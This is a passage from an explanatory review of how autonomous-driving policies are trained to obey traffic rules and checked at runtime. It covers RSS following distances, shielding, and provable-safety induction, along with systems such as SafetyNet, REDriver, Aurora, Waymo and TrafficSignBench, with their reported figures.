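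The same approach covers a vehicle coming the wrong way down the lane. Under RSS, both drivers should brake, and the one on the wrong side should brake harder. If the van were driving towards the car, each at 20 m/s, the safe gap would be 95 metres, assuming that each driver takes half a second to react and that the car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the van at 8 m/s².

The rules apply to one other vehicle at a time. For each nearby vehicle, the checker calculates the highest acceleration the rules allow the car, then applies the lowest of these limits, so it never has to check every combination of vehicles. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose rules that don't conflict. If the car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with braking for the van, and the checker would have to consider all the vehicles together.

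### What the checker does with a plan

Suppose the policy's plan is to hold 20 m/s for the next two seconds, 30 metres behind the van. The checker first predicts what the van and other vehicles might do. It could use their most likely paths, but drivers don't always follow them. It could assume that every vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. Wang and Althoff instead calculate every position that each vehicle could reach while obeying traffic rules, a method called reachability analysis. In one of their motorway scenes, predictions based on hard braking were good enough for 0.4 seconds, but by one second they failed to cover a lane-changing vehicle that the reachable positions included.

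Next, the checker tests the plan. The margin is −5 metres, so the plan fails. If it had passed, the car would have carried it out unchanged.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the ways a checker can intervene into masking, replacement and projection. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose, then swaps an unsafe action for a prepared safe fallback or a random safe action. Projection finds the safe action closest to the one the policy chose.

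As with the rule-based loss, the highest compliant speed for the car behind the van is 19.07 m/s. The table shows what each method does if the policy would otherwise choose 20 m/s. For masking, the policy can choose only whole numbers of metres per second.

| Method | What the checker does | New target speed |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Removes every speed from 20 m/s up | 19 m/s, if the policy picks the fastest one left |
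| Replacement | Discards the plan and starts the fallback | 0, if the fallback is a full stop |
| Projection | Finds the nearest compliant speed | 19.07 m/s |

A car can't change speed instantly, so in each case the checker commands braking. Braking at 4 m/s² makes the gap compliant after about 0.23 seconds, when the car is doing 19.1 m/s and the gap has grown by about 10 centimetres. If the policy immediately outputs 20 m/s again, the checker has to reject it, because the safe gap at that speed is still 35 metres.

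Projection needs no weight, unlike the rule-based loss, so nobody has to retune it for a different gap.

Each method needs something different from the checker. Masking requires the set of safe actions in advance, which is easy for a short list of speeds but hard for continuous steering and braking. Krasowski and colleagues propose a continuous version that treats the safe actions as a box centred within the full range of actions, and they accept that this can exclude many safe ones. Projection stays close to the policy's chosen action, but the checker has to solve an optimisation problem in time, and a solution has to exist. Replacement needs only one safe action, and a prepared fallback is the only feasible choice when there is no time to compute others.

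### The guarantee and its assumptions

Testing one plan protects the car only briefly. Formal-methods researchers extend the protection to the whole drive by induction, a form of proof that establishes a starting case and then shows that each case leads to the next:

1. The car starts in a state from which it can carry out a safe fallback.
2. The checker accepts a plan only if the plan keeps the car safe and leads to another state with a safe fallback.
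3. If the checker can't find such a plan, the car carries out the fallback it already has.

The car therefore always has a safe way out. The proof does not depend on how the policy chose its plan, so it holds for any policy, even a random one. The checker may reject some safe plans, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

The checker also doesn't need a perfect model of traffic. Krasowski and colleagues require a "conformant" model, one that allows for everything the real vehicles could do and possibly more. A simple model can meet that standard by using worst-case assumptions, so the checker can be much simpler than real traffic.

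For following distance, the fallback is to brake at 4 m/s² to a stop. From 35 metres behind, that stops the car just as it reaches the bumper of a van that braked at 8 m/s². (A real checker would add a buffer.)

The guarantee does not yet cover the car in the running example. At 30 metres, the fallback cannot prevent a collision if the van brakes as hard as it can, and the car remains at risk until it restores a safe gap. With the checker running since the start of the drive, the car should have got into this position only if another road user broke one of the guarantee's assumptions, for example by cutting in too close.

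| Assumption | What it means for the car and the van |
|---|---|
| The car starts with a safe fallback | The gap is at least 35 metres when the checker takes over |
| Sensing is accurate, or its errors have known limits | The van is where the sensors place it, at the speed they measure |
| The model covers how the car can move | The car responds within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, even on a wet road |
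| Others stay within assumed limits | The van never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses |
| The written rule is right | The formula reflects the law, and the checker knows when it applies |
| The equipment works, and works in time | The checker reaches its verdict before the car has to act, and the brakes obey |

The proof depends on all of these assumptions. If the van brakes at 9 m/s² instead of 8, a car that kept exactly 35 metres behind will hit it at about 17 km/h. Many researchers also weaken the guarantee to what Krasowski and colleagues call "legal safety", which doesn't count unavoidable crashes that other people cause.

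### Testing the guarantee

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes software that builds the checker, called a shield, from a rule written in temporal logic and a rough model of the surroundings. The software treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings move, the system responds, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. It finds every position from which the system can keep playing forever without losing, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those positions.

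The shield blocks actions that could make a later violation unavoidable. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre water tank must not overflow, water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later action could prevent.

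In the small driving test, a car had to circle a block on a 480-by-480-pixel map without hitting a wall. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and the software built the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The method does not scale easily, because building the shield takes much more work as the number of situations it has to distinguish grows.

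Krasowski and colleagues found 47 papers on methods with hard guarantees and tested all three kinds of intervention with five learning algorithms. Every method kept the system safe. Replacement performed best on average, even though it is relatively simple. But the tasks were balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. The ranking could differ in traffic, where an abrupt fallback can surprise the driver behind.

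In a more demanding test, Wang and Althoff replaced the policy with random actions in 2,816 scenes from drone recordings of German motorways, and a projection-based checker corrected those actions. The car caused no collisions. This is the clearest support for the idea that the guarantee doesn't depend on the policy.

Other results from the same test were worse. In 17.6% of the scenes, the checker could not find a safe plan from the starting position, so the first assumption in the table failed before the drive began. The checker is cautious, so some of those positions may have been safe. In another 11.5%, the drive ended in a collision that the researchers attribute to other vehicles. The checker also took an average of 473 milliseconds per plan, although the car was supposed to replan every 400. Wang and Althoff expect to speed it up by removing its Python code.

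The guarantee also depends heavily on the values assumed. Wang and Althoff assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and that vehicles can brake at up to 11.5 m/s², which is harder than most road cars can manage. With those values, a checker with a correct proof would let the car follow the van at 72 km/h with a gap of 6 metres, little more than a car's length.

A collision-free record also does not guarantee safety. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a lane-changing policy had no collisions while training under a safety supervisor, but collided in 8.6% of episodes without the supervisor. The supervisor relied on a model of when human drivers change lanes. Wang and Althoff classify this approach as having no guarantee because the model's predictions might be wrong.

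### A learned planner with a fallback in San Francisco

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put a checker on a real car. They worked at Woven Planet, a Toyota company, and trained a planner by imitation on 300 hours of human driving. Their checker puts every plan through three groups of tests:

- Can the car physically follow the path, within limits on acceleration, steering and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes)?
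- Does the plan run a red light or stop sign, violate someone's right of way, or leave the drivable surface?
- Does the plan overlap the predicted position of another road user, or come too close in distance or time?

If a plan fails any test, the software generates alternatives that follow the lane while keeping speed, keeping distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same tests on these and uses the passing alternative most similar to the rejected plan. This is a form of replacement, but it shares projection's aim of staying close to the original plan.

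The planner was tested with and without the checker in closed-loop simulation, using 80 hours of recorded driving held out of training.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Planner alone | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Falling well behind the human driver | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The checker reduced collisions by 95%. Uncomfortable braking fell almost as much, which partly answers the worry that a checker makes the ride jerky. However, the car was slower, with almost 30% more cases of falling well behind the human driver. The checker also kept collisions close to zero for planners trained on as little as five hours of driving, so it could compensate for the flaws of a poor planner as well as those of a fairly good one.

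Many of the problems the runtime check caught were ordinary driving mistakes. The planner cut corners too closely and treated buses and other large vehicles as if they were car-sized. It sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights.

Vitelli and colleagues describe the system as offering safety guarantees, but it had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or about one every 220 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres of something as a collision. They explain that the checker didn't limit how close the car could get to the edge of its lane, and didn't fully allow for errors in predicting other road users. In one simulated failure, the car was near the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and none of the fallbacks left a comfortable distance between them. The induction failed because the checker had accepted a plan that led to a state without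 a safe fallback.

The team then drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with human safety drivers. At the simulated collision rate, a drive of that length would include 0.7 collisions on average, so it was too short to be strong evidence of how safe the system was. The checker handed control to the fallback for about 7.9% of the driving time, or nearly five minutes in every hour, so the quality of the driving depended heavily on the fallback.

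A checker like this might not have flagged the car behind the van. Vitelli and colleagues count a close call when the car is less than one second behind another vehicle, which is 20 metres at 20 m/s. A checker with the same limit would accept a gap of 30 metres at that speed.

### Repairing plans to fit the traffic code

Most checkers cover collisions and a handful of other rules. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) tried to enforce a much larger part of Chinese traffic law in *REDriver*. They added their checker to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo's planner is largely hand-engineered, but the checker uses only the planner's output and the predicted surroundings, so it could in principle also work with a learned policy.

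REDriver calculates the margin for each traffic rule over the whole plan. If a margin falls below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest moment it does and uses gradients to identify which part of the plan, such as speed, position or direction, would improve the margin most if changed. It then changes that part, halving the change if the margin gets worse. The mathematics is similar to that of a rule-based loss, but REDriver adjusts one plan on the road instead of the policy's weights in training.

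The team chose three junctions where Apollo often broke traffic-light rules and simulated each one 100 times at every threshold. The table shows how many runs complied.

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, best threshold | REDriver, highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

The first two improvements are large, though the best threshold comes from the same runs that measured them. Too high a threshold removes most of the benefit because many lawful plans have a margin of about 1. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans that REDriver altered from under 4% to over 40%, and the number of compliant runs fell from 96 to 35. At the T-junction, heavy traffic often made Apollo issue an emergency stop command, which takes priority over a repaired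 plan.

Checking also reduced unnecessary stops in one case. Apollo sometimes stopped at green lights when it had room to go, which breaks a traffic rule. REDriver made it proceed, and the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45.

REDriver's checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, so it is far faster than the reachability method, but its guarantee is much weaker. Sun and colleagues show that each repair increases the plan's margin, but they don't show that the margin becomes positive or that the car can follow the new path. In their worked example, the car is approaching a light that will turn red, and REDriver moves only one point of the plan, back by 7.7 metres. Under the repaired plan, the car would cover about 3 metres in two seconds and nearly 17 metres in the next two, and it would still end just past the stop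 line. Apollo keeps replanning, so the car would not normally follow such a plan to its end, and the simulated runs show that the repairs usually help. But the repairs don't give the car a fallback that the checker has already found to be safe, which the induction requires.

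## The case for doing both

A runtime checker can stop a bad plan, but it can't make the policy drive well. Wang and Althoff's checker kept a car that chose its actions at random from causing a collision, but passengers would still find such driving unacceptable. Training can improve the driving, but some violations remain. After Dagda and colleagues put Highway Code rules into the reward, their policy still broke the following-distance rule in about 10% of the cases where it applied. Developers who combine the two use training to make bad plans rare and a checker to limit the harm from those that remain.

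A checker alone is an awkward way to enforce a rule, as the car 30 metres behind the van shows. Suppose the policy never learned the 35-metre rule and keeps outputting 20 m/s. If the checker replaces each rejected plan with braking at 4 m/s², the car brakes for about 1.6 seconds and slows to about 14 m/s before the gap reaches 35 metres. Projection is gentler because it allows the highest compliant speed at each moment, but the gap then takes about 21 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of 35 metres, and the checker has to correct the policy the whole time. A policy that has learned the rule slows to about 19 m/s without any correction and reaches 35 metres in just over five seconds.

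*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026), which tests its method on simulated racing, gives a similar reason for training first. An unsafe policy triggers frequent or large corrections, and because the checker prioritises the constraint over the task, the car can end up behaving very differently from how its designers intended. The method therefore trains the policy towards the corrected action. In the example, the training target would be 19.07 m/s instead of the recorded driver's 20 m/s.

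According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most checkers added at deployment interrupt only when the policy is about to do something unsafe. By then, the remaining safe options may be poor.

### Aurora's invariants

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, calls its combination of learned driving and fixed rules "Verifiable AI". In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, its chief executive, Chris Urmson (2024), uses a motorway lane change to show what the traffic code can't settle. The truck can move over if the next lane is empty, but not if a vehicle is alongside. When the gap is small, the decision depends on whether the driver behind it is slowing to make room and how close the truck is to its exit. Aurora writes the code's clear rules, such as stopping at a red light, into the system as invariants, conditions that must always hold,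 and trains the rest of the driving on what expert drivers do.

Urmson objects to purely end-to-end systems on practical grounds. He argues that developers who find their policy rolling through stop signs will add code to prevent it, then more code for the next fault, until nobody can maintain the result. He expects every system sold as end-to-end to need such additions. Tesla's version 12 is at best a weak counterexample, given how it handled the stop sign in Musk's livestream.

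In *AI Alignment*, Bagnell (2024) describes where Aurora's invariants apply. Many times a second, the software proposes a range of manoeuvres, ranks them and follows the best. It proposes only paths that the truck can physically drive. More complicated requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another, apply during ranking. A learned score favours the manoeuvres an expert driver would probably choose.

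The invariants therefore influence the choice of plan, whereas a runtime checker tests a plan the policy has already chosen. If an invariant counts against the best-scoring manoeuvre, the truck can take another with a high learned score and may not need an abrupt fallback. Bagnell doesn't explain whether breaking an invariant disqualifies a manoeuvre or only lowers its rank, which matters greatly for any guarantee.

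Many of the invariants cover rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Expert drivers may never have encountered these events, so recordings of how they respond are missing or unreliable. But an invariant such as "don't leave the roadway" requires the software to represent the roadway explicitly. A policy that turns camera images directly into steering has no such representation for engineers to apply the rule to.

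Following distance doesn't clearly belong on either side, because Aurora would have to choose the numbers in the formula before it could write the rule as an invariant. The rule is hardest to apply when another driver cuts in, and how quickly to slow down afterward is one of Urmson's examples of something the code doesn't specify.

Both articles are company statements. They explain the design but give no figures for how often an invariant changes a decision or how well the truck would drive without invariants.

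### Waymo's critic and validation layer

Waymo also trains for compliance and checks the result. Its December 2025 *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic, all built from one large "foundation model". Waymo trains large versions of the Driver to produce "safe, comfortable, and compliant" driving, then trains smaller versions, which run in the car, to imitate the large ones. Waymo also trains the Driver with reinforcement learning in simulation.

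The Critic, a learned model that grades driving, searches the records of Waymo's driverless trips for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, lists what the Critic looks for, including unsafe driving, breaches of traffic law, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. The Critic improves later versions of the Driver but doesn't correct the car during a trip.

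Waymo assigns that job to a separate onboard validation layer. It checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. In the August 2026 article, Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

That is hard to reconcile with the small, readable component that advocates of runtime checking usually describe. If a neural network decides whether a plan breaks the law, the proof by induction no longer holds unless someone also proves that the network never accepts an unsafe plan. The learned part might have a smaller role, such as interpreting a police officer's signals while fixed formulas handle speeds and distances, but Waymo doesn't explain how it divides the work. Nuro's CIMRL, with its learned risk estimate, blurred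 the same distinction from the other direction. Sorting real systems into learned policies and fixed checkers is therefore less useful than the debate makes it seem.

It is also unclear how independent the layer is. In Waymo's 2025 description, one network, the World Decoder, generates both the trajectories and the signals for validating them. If that network failed to register a pedestrian, both could be wrong. Waymo says a Driver without a good Critic risks "grading its own homework", but the Driver and Critic share a foundation model, so they may miss the same things.

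In the 2025 article, Waymo reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, after well over 100 million driverless miles. This result is for the whole system and doesn't show how much training and the validation layer each contributed. Neither article gives the number of plans the layer rejects or the share of those rejections that were right. Waymo's cars have also driven past stopped school buses despite having both protections.

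### What happens after an intervention

An override can leave the policy in an unfamiliar position. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a robot arm. They trained two vision-language-action models to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Then they placed an obstacle in the arm's direct path, and the checker used projection to prevent collisions.

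The table gives the share of attempts in which the arm finished the task, first for the sponge and then for the drawer. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Demonstrations used in training | Checker | π0.5 model | GR00T model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct paths only | Off | 30%, 45% | 35%, 70% |
| Direct paths only | On | 5%, 5% | 40%, 40% |
| Varied paths, no blocking obstacle | On | 65%, 75% | 75%, 70% |
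| Several ways around an obstacle | On | 75%, 90% | 75%, 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every attempt with the checker off, even when it finished the task, and in none with the checker on. But with the checker on, π0.5 finished the task in only one attempt in 20, because the corrections moved the arm to positions that the demonstrations hadn't covered. More varied demonstrations solved most of the problem without increasing the amount of data, and they didn't need to include a blocking obstacle.

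The π0.5 sponge policies trained on more varied demonstrations still needed the checker. With it switched off, the arm avoided collisions in 65% to 80% of attempts with familiar obstacles and in 35% to 50% with unfamiliar ones.

For a car, developers could add recordings that start from the positions the car reaches after a checker corrects it, or keep the checker running while the policy trains.

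### Policies that depend on their checker

Training with the checker on can teach a policy to rely on it. Suppose the checker reduces every speed above 19.07 m/s to 19.07. Outputs of 19.07, 20 and 30 m/s then produce the same driving and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the lawful output. If someone later removes the checker, the car will drive at whatever speed the policy outputs.

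The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as α × (correction)². The penalty is then zero for an output of 19.07 m/s, about 0.86α for 20 m/s, and about 119α for 30 m/s.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried several values of α on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. The score, out of 250, depends only on how closely the drone follows the path. Every policy trained with a checker also started each training flight from a state the checker could keep safe.

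| Training | Score with checker | Score without checker |
|---|---|---|
| No checker or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Checker, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Checker, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Checker, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Checker, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy trained without a checker lost about a tenth of its score when the researchers added one. Part of that loss was unavoidable because the figure of eight the drone had to follow extended slightly beyond its position limits. With a light penalty, the policies trained with a checker did best while it was on but could barely fly the path without it. At α = 10, removing the checker no longer affected the average score. However, every policy broke the position limits once the checker was off.

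Training with the checker also reduced "chattering", in which a policy repeatedly chooses actions that would break a limit and the checker repeatedly blocks them. At α = 1, a measure of abrupt control changes fell from 16.4 to 7.5.

However, the experiment gives only weak evidence that training with a checker produces a better final policy than training with a fixed penalty. A policy trained with a fixed penalty for breaking the limits, instead of the checker, scored 210.3 once the researchers added the checker. That is within 2% of the best result and well within the variation between flights. The clearer benefit came during training, when policies with the checker broke the limits in about 0.2% of steps, compared with at least 67% for those without it. This matters if a policy trains on a real machine, but much less if it trains in a simulator, as driving policies usually do.

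Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, found an even stronger dependence in a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with checker | Success without checker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither checker nor penalty | Not reported | 51.4% |
| Checker only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
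| Checker and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the checker was removed after training, the policy trained with only the checker did worse than one trained with no protection. Adding the penalty during training prevented most of this loss in performance, and training with the penalty alone worked nearly as well. The checker helped training more when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7% for the combination and 87.6% for the penalty alone.

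Yang and colleagues conclude that a policy trained with both can run without a checker. This appeals to them because they work on humanoid robots, whose noisy sensors and limited computing power make runtime checking difficult. Their robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a checker. But removing the checker raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a reason to keep it in a car.

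### When dependence does no harm

A policy's dependence on its checker may not matter if the checker is always there. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that training and driving with the same checker need not reduce long-run performance. The proof assumes a perfect checker, which replaces an action with a safe one whenever, and only when, the original would lead to a state from which nothing can guarantee safety. The policy can still do anything a safe policy could do, so it can learn to perform as well as the best safe policy.

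Checkers for real traffic are not perfect in this sense. They reject some safe plans, and the best plan may be among them. The theorem also assumes that training finds a near-optimal policy and that the physics and the reward stay the same.

Oh and colleagues' experiments also bear on Waymo's "AI-based" layer. They trained a simulated robot car with two kinds of checker, each with a learned fallback. The first relied on a network's estimate of whether an action was safe, and the car sometimes broke the safety limits during training. The second simulated the action followed by the fallback, and accepted the action only if the car could then come to a stop. With that checker, the car broke no limits in any of five training runs on either of two tasks. A checker can evidently contain learned parts and keep its guarantee, provided that it doesn't rely on a network's estimate to decide whether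 a plan passes. The second checker needed a simulator that predicted the car's motion accurately.

The policy and checker also have to stay matched as the vehicle changes. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) varied a system's mass and braking force without updating its checker, which led to collisions, mostly when the mass was high or the brakes were weak. Correcting the checker's assumptions eliminated the collisions, but the checker then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the policy with the corrected checker recovered some performance, mainly for systems that could accelerate harder.

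If a heavier load reduced the braking rate of the car behind the van from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap would grow from 35 to about 52 metres. A checker with the new value would keep the car safe, but it would reject the 35-metre gap the policy had learned to keep. Developers can therefore replace one part without redoing the other's safety proof, as advocates of checkers promise, but they may have to retrain the policy to restore good driving.

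### A responsibility-sensitive checker at a junction

In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues combined the two approaches at a simulated junction without lights or signs, where German law gives priority to vehicles from the right. The policy could drive at 5 m/s, creep at 1 m/s or brake. The checker used Mobileye's RSS formulas to identify dangerous situations, and braked in them if the policy had not chosen to brake.

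A separate program identified the vehicles with priority for the policy. The program also recorded a violation if the car was in the junction while a vehicle with priority was within 30 metres or three seconds of it. The researchers taught the rule either with a single penalty for each drive with a violation or with a small reward for every moment the car complied. They then took the better version and added a penalty for being in an unsafe situation, the checker, or both. The table shows the results of 2,000 test drives for each policy.

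| Training and checking | Reached the goal | Collided | Broke the priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No priority rule in the reward | 88.6% | 10.9% | 33.3% |
| Single penalty for a violation | 93.3% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Steady reward for complying | 97.1% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| Steady reward + unsafe-situation penalty | 88.2% | 11.7% | 28.2% |
| Steady reward + checker | 96.4% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Steady reward + checker + penalty | 98.6% | 0% | 2.6% |

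Training the system to obey the rule cut violations by more than two-thirds, and then adding a runtime checker eliminated the remaining collisions. Few results in the driving literature support doing both as directly.

The penalty for unsafe situations made things much worse when used without the checker. A car that had already crossed the stop line lost points at every step it waited there, so it learned to escape the penalty by driving on, even into the path of another vehicle. When the checker braked in those situations, the same penalty helped.

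The best combination still broke the priority rule in 2.6% of drives, or about 52 of 2,000. RSS checks for dangerous situations, and a driver can fail to give way without creating one. Having no collisions in 2,000 drives is also consistent with a true collision rate as high as about one in 670. The test covered one junction, where the other vehicles obeyed the priority rule and the checker received their exact positions from the simulator.

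Zhang and colleagues did not test these last two policies with the checker removed. Violations may therefore have fallen from 9.6% to 2.6% because the policy learned the rule better, or only because the checker braked for it during the test. Given the drone and robot results, it would be unwise to assume that the policy could obey the rule without the checker.

Other combinations have not eliminated collisions. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) combined constrained reinforcement learning with a checker and still reported two collisions in 400 simulated merges in medium traffic. It gives the collision rate as 0.05, but two in 400 is 0.005. The paper suggests tuning the penalties, the cost limit and how far ahead the checker predicts, so its result depends on settings as well as the design.

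### A learned forecast inside a planner

Some violations become unavoidable before any plan the system is considering breaks a rule. Huang, Mair and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a no-overtaking sign while overtaking a long truck on a motorway. Their planner plans two seconds ahead, and each plan to continue overtaking is lawful for those two seconds until the car is too close to the sign to have room to move back into the right-hand lane.

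They address this by training a critic, a network that predicts the total reward from a given position onwards, with the rule margins as the main reward. (This is unrelated to Waymo's Critic, which grades driving afterwards.) A conventional planner generates candidate paths and discards any that the car can't physically follow or that lead to a collision. It then chooses among the rest using a cost that includes the critic's prediction, so other costs can outweigh a predicted rule violation.

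The team used 100 scenarios from recordings of German motorways and added a no-overtaking sign to each. In their example, the critic's values began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner that checked the rule only within its two-second horizon. At the test cars' starting speed of 15 m/s, the difference of about 20 metres gives a little over a second of extra warning. The values also fell earlier for a car in the left-hand lane, which needs more time to move over.

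The comparison is not entirely fair, because the critic received the distance to any sign within 100 metres, while the simpler planner's detection range was set to 50 metres. Some of the extra warning may come from detecting the sign earlier, which a developer could also achieve by increasing the planner's range setting.

For following distance, the critic marked larger areas behind other vehicles as risky, including parts of the neighbouring lanes, which allows for lane changes. Its predictions came to explain about 90% of the variation in the rewards that followed. But the average reward in that phase of training fell early on from about 300 to 150 and stayed there. The researchers suspect overfitting. The critic performed worst on the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left, which depends heavily on what other vehicles do.

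Huang, Mair and colleagues show these results mainly as maps of the critic's values and don't report how often the car broke each rule with and without the critic. The maps are good evidence that a learned forecast can extend a planner's view beyond two seconds, but whether the car then obeys more rules remains untested.

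## Does trained-in compliance hold in rare situations?

Putting a rule into the loss or the reward makes a policy obey it more often in situations like those it trained on. A developer who relies on training alone also needs the policy to obey the rule in situations that were rare or absent in training. A situation can be rare for three reasons.

Sometimes the rule stays the same and only the conditions are unusual. Suppose ice cuts both braking rates in the running example to a quarter, so the car can brake at 1 m/s² and the van at 2 m/s². At 20 m/s the safe gap is now 10 + 200 − 100 = 110 metres, and a car 30 metres behind the van is 80 metres short instead of 5. A policy that learned on dry roads to keep 35 metres will break the rule badly. Dagda and colleagues' imitation-only policy, which obeyed the safe-speed rule 43.6% of the time on ice, may have had a similar problem.

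In other cases the rule itself seldom applies. Railway crossings and school zones are ordinary, but most drives include neither, so recordings of normal driving contain few examples. Some situations, such as a police officer waving traffic into another lane, are missing from training altogether.

| What is rare | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions | Following distance on ice | The same rule tested with and without the unusual condition |
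| The rule | Stopping at a railway crossing | Violations as a share of the times the rule applied |
| The whole situation | An officer's hand signals | Tests on situations that developers kept out of training |

*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, is an example of the first kind of test. It pairs each altered route with an ordinary route at the same place. *BLUE* (2026) reports 100 pairs, with changes ranging from irrelevant visual details to crossing animals and fully blocked roads. The benchmark measures the change in score as a percentage of the ordinary score, so a planner that drops from 60 to 45 has lost 25%. Without the ordinary routes, a low score on the altered ones might only mean that the planner is weak everywhere.

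Compliance with a rule that seldom applies is hard to verify because it takes a lot of driving to encounter the rule often enough. If a policy obeys a rule in all of n independent encounters, the usual 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate under 1% therefore takes about 300 encounters without a violation. If the rule applies once per 1,000 km, that means 300,000 km of driving. For red lights, which a city car might meet every kilometre, the same test would take only 300 km.

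Nobody can calculate a rate like this for situations absent from training, because nobody has a list of them to sample from. Developers can test some of these situations, but they then have to judge how far the results apply to the others.

### Why training might be enough, and why it might not

One reason for optimism is that developers choose what the policy trains on, so they can make rules that rarely apply on the road come up often in training. They can repeat hard recordings, which helped Lu and colleagues on their hardest scenes, and they can put a railway crossing into every simulated drive.

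A policy might also handle situations it has never encountered, if what it learned was general enough. This is the main hope behind building policies on large pretrained models. A vision-language model has probably been trained on thousands of pictures and descriptions of police officers, so a policy built on one may be able to interpret an officer's raised hand even if no driving recording contains one.

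However, developers can only oversample situations they have thought of, and more ordinary data is a poor substitute. *SAH-Drive* (2025) cites STR2, a learned planner that achieved the best result on a standard set of nuPlan scenes by using a larger network and more training data. On interPlan, a set of rare scenes, STR2 was only slightly better than PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. *SAH-Drive* attributes this to the lack of such scenes in nuPlan's training data.

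Averages can also hide a rule that a policy always breaks, as Dagda and colleagues' overall pass rate did, so a test of rare rules has to score each rule separately.

### What TrafficSignBench tested

*TrafficSignBench*, from September 2026, tests compliance with 34 road signs from the Russian traffic code, which follows an international convention. In each of the six other countries the researchers checked, between 84% and 100% of these signs have an equivalent. Some signs share a test, so there are 29 types of scenario: six about giving way, four about speed, eight about obstacles and reserved lanes, and eleven about routing, such as no-entry signs and banned turns.

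The researchers placed the signs on pieces of Moscow's real road map and let each planner drive in closed loop. They designed the scenes so a planner would rarely comply by luck. At a give-way sign, a convoy arrives on the main road just as the car reaches the junction. In the routing scenes, the prohibited road is the shortest way to the destination. Each type has 800 training scenes and 200 test scenes, on different maps. A drive succeeds only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

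Eight of the 17 planners are ordinary ones. Five of these are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula, and the other three are learned. CaRL and PPO learned by reinforcement, and PlanT-2 learned by imitation. Another eight are the same planners with the sign's rule imposed on their actions as they drive, for example by braking hard before a stop line, so they closely resemble a policy with a runtime checker.

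The last is a fine-tuned PlanT-2. To train it, the researchers ran all eight constrained planners through every training scene, kept up to two of the best successful drives, and had PlanT-2 imitate them. They gave it the type of each sign as an input, put extra weight on the moments when a sign mattered, and limited any one family of signs to a quarter of each training batch.

The table gives the percentage of successful drives for the learned planners and the best of the formula-based ones.

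| Planner | Giving way | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best car-following formula | 17.4 | 34.6 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 3.0 | 17.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| CaRL | 2.0 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| PlanT-2 | 5.8 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.8 | 58.4 | 72.3 |
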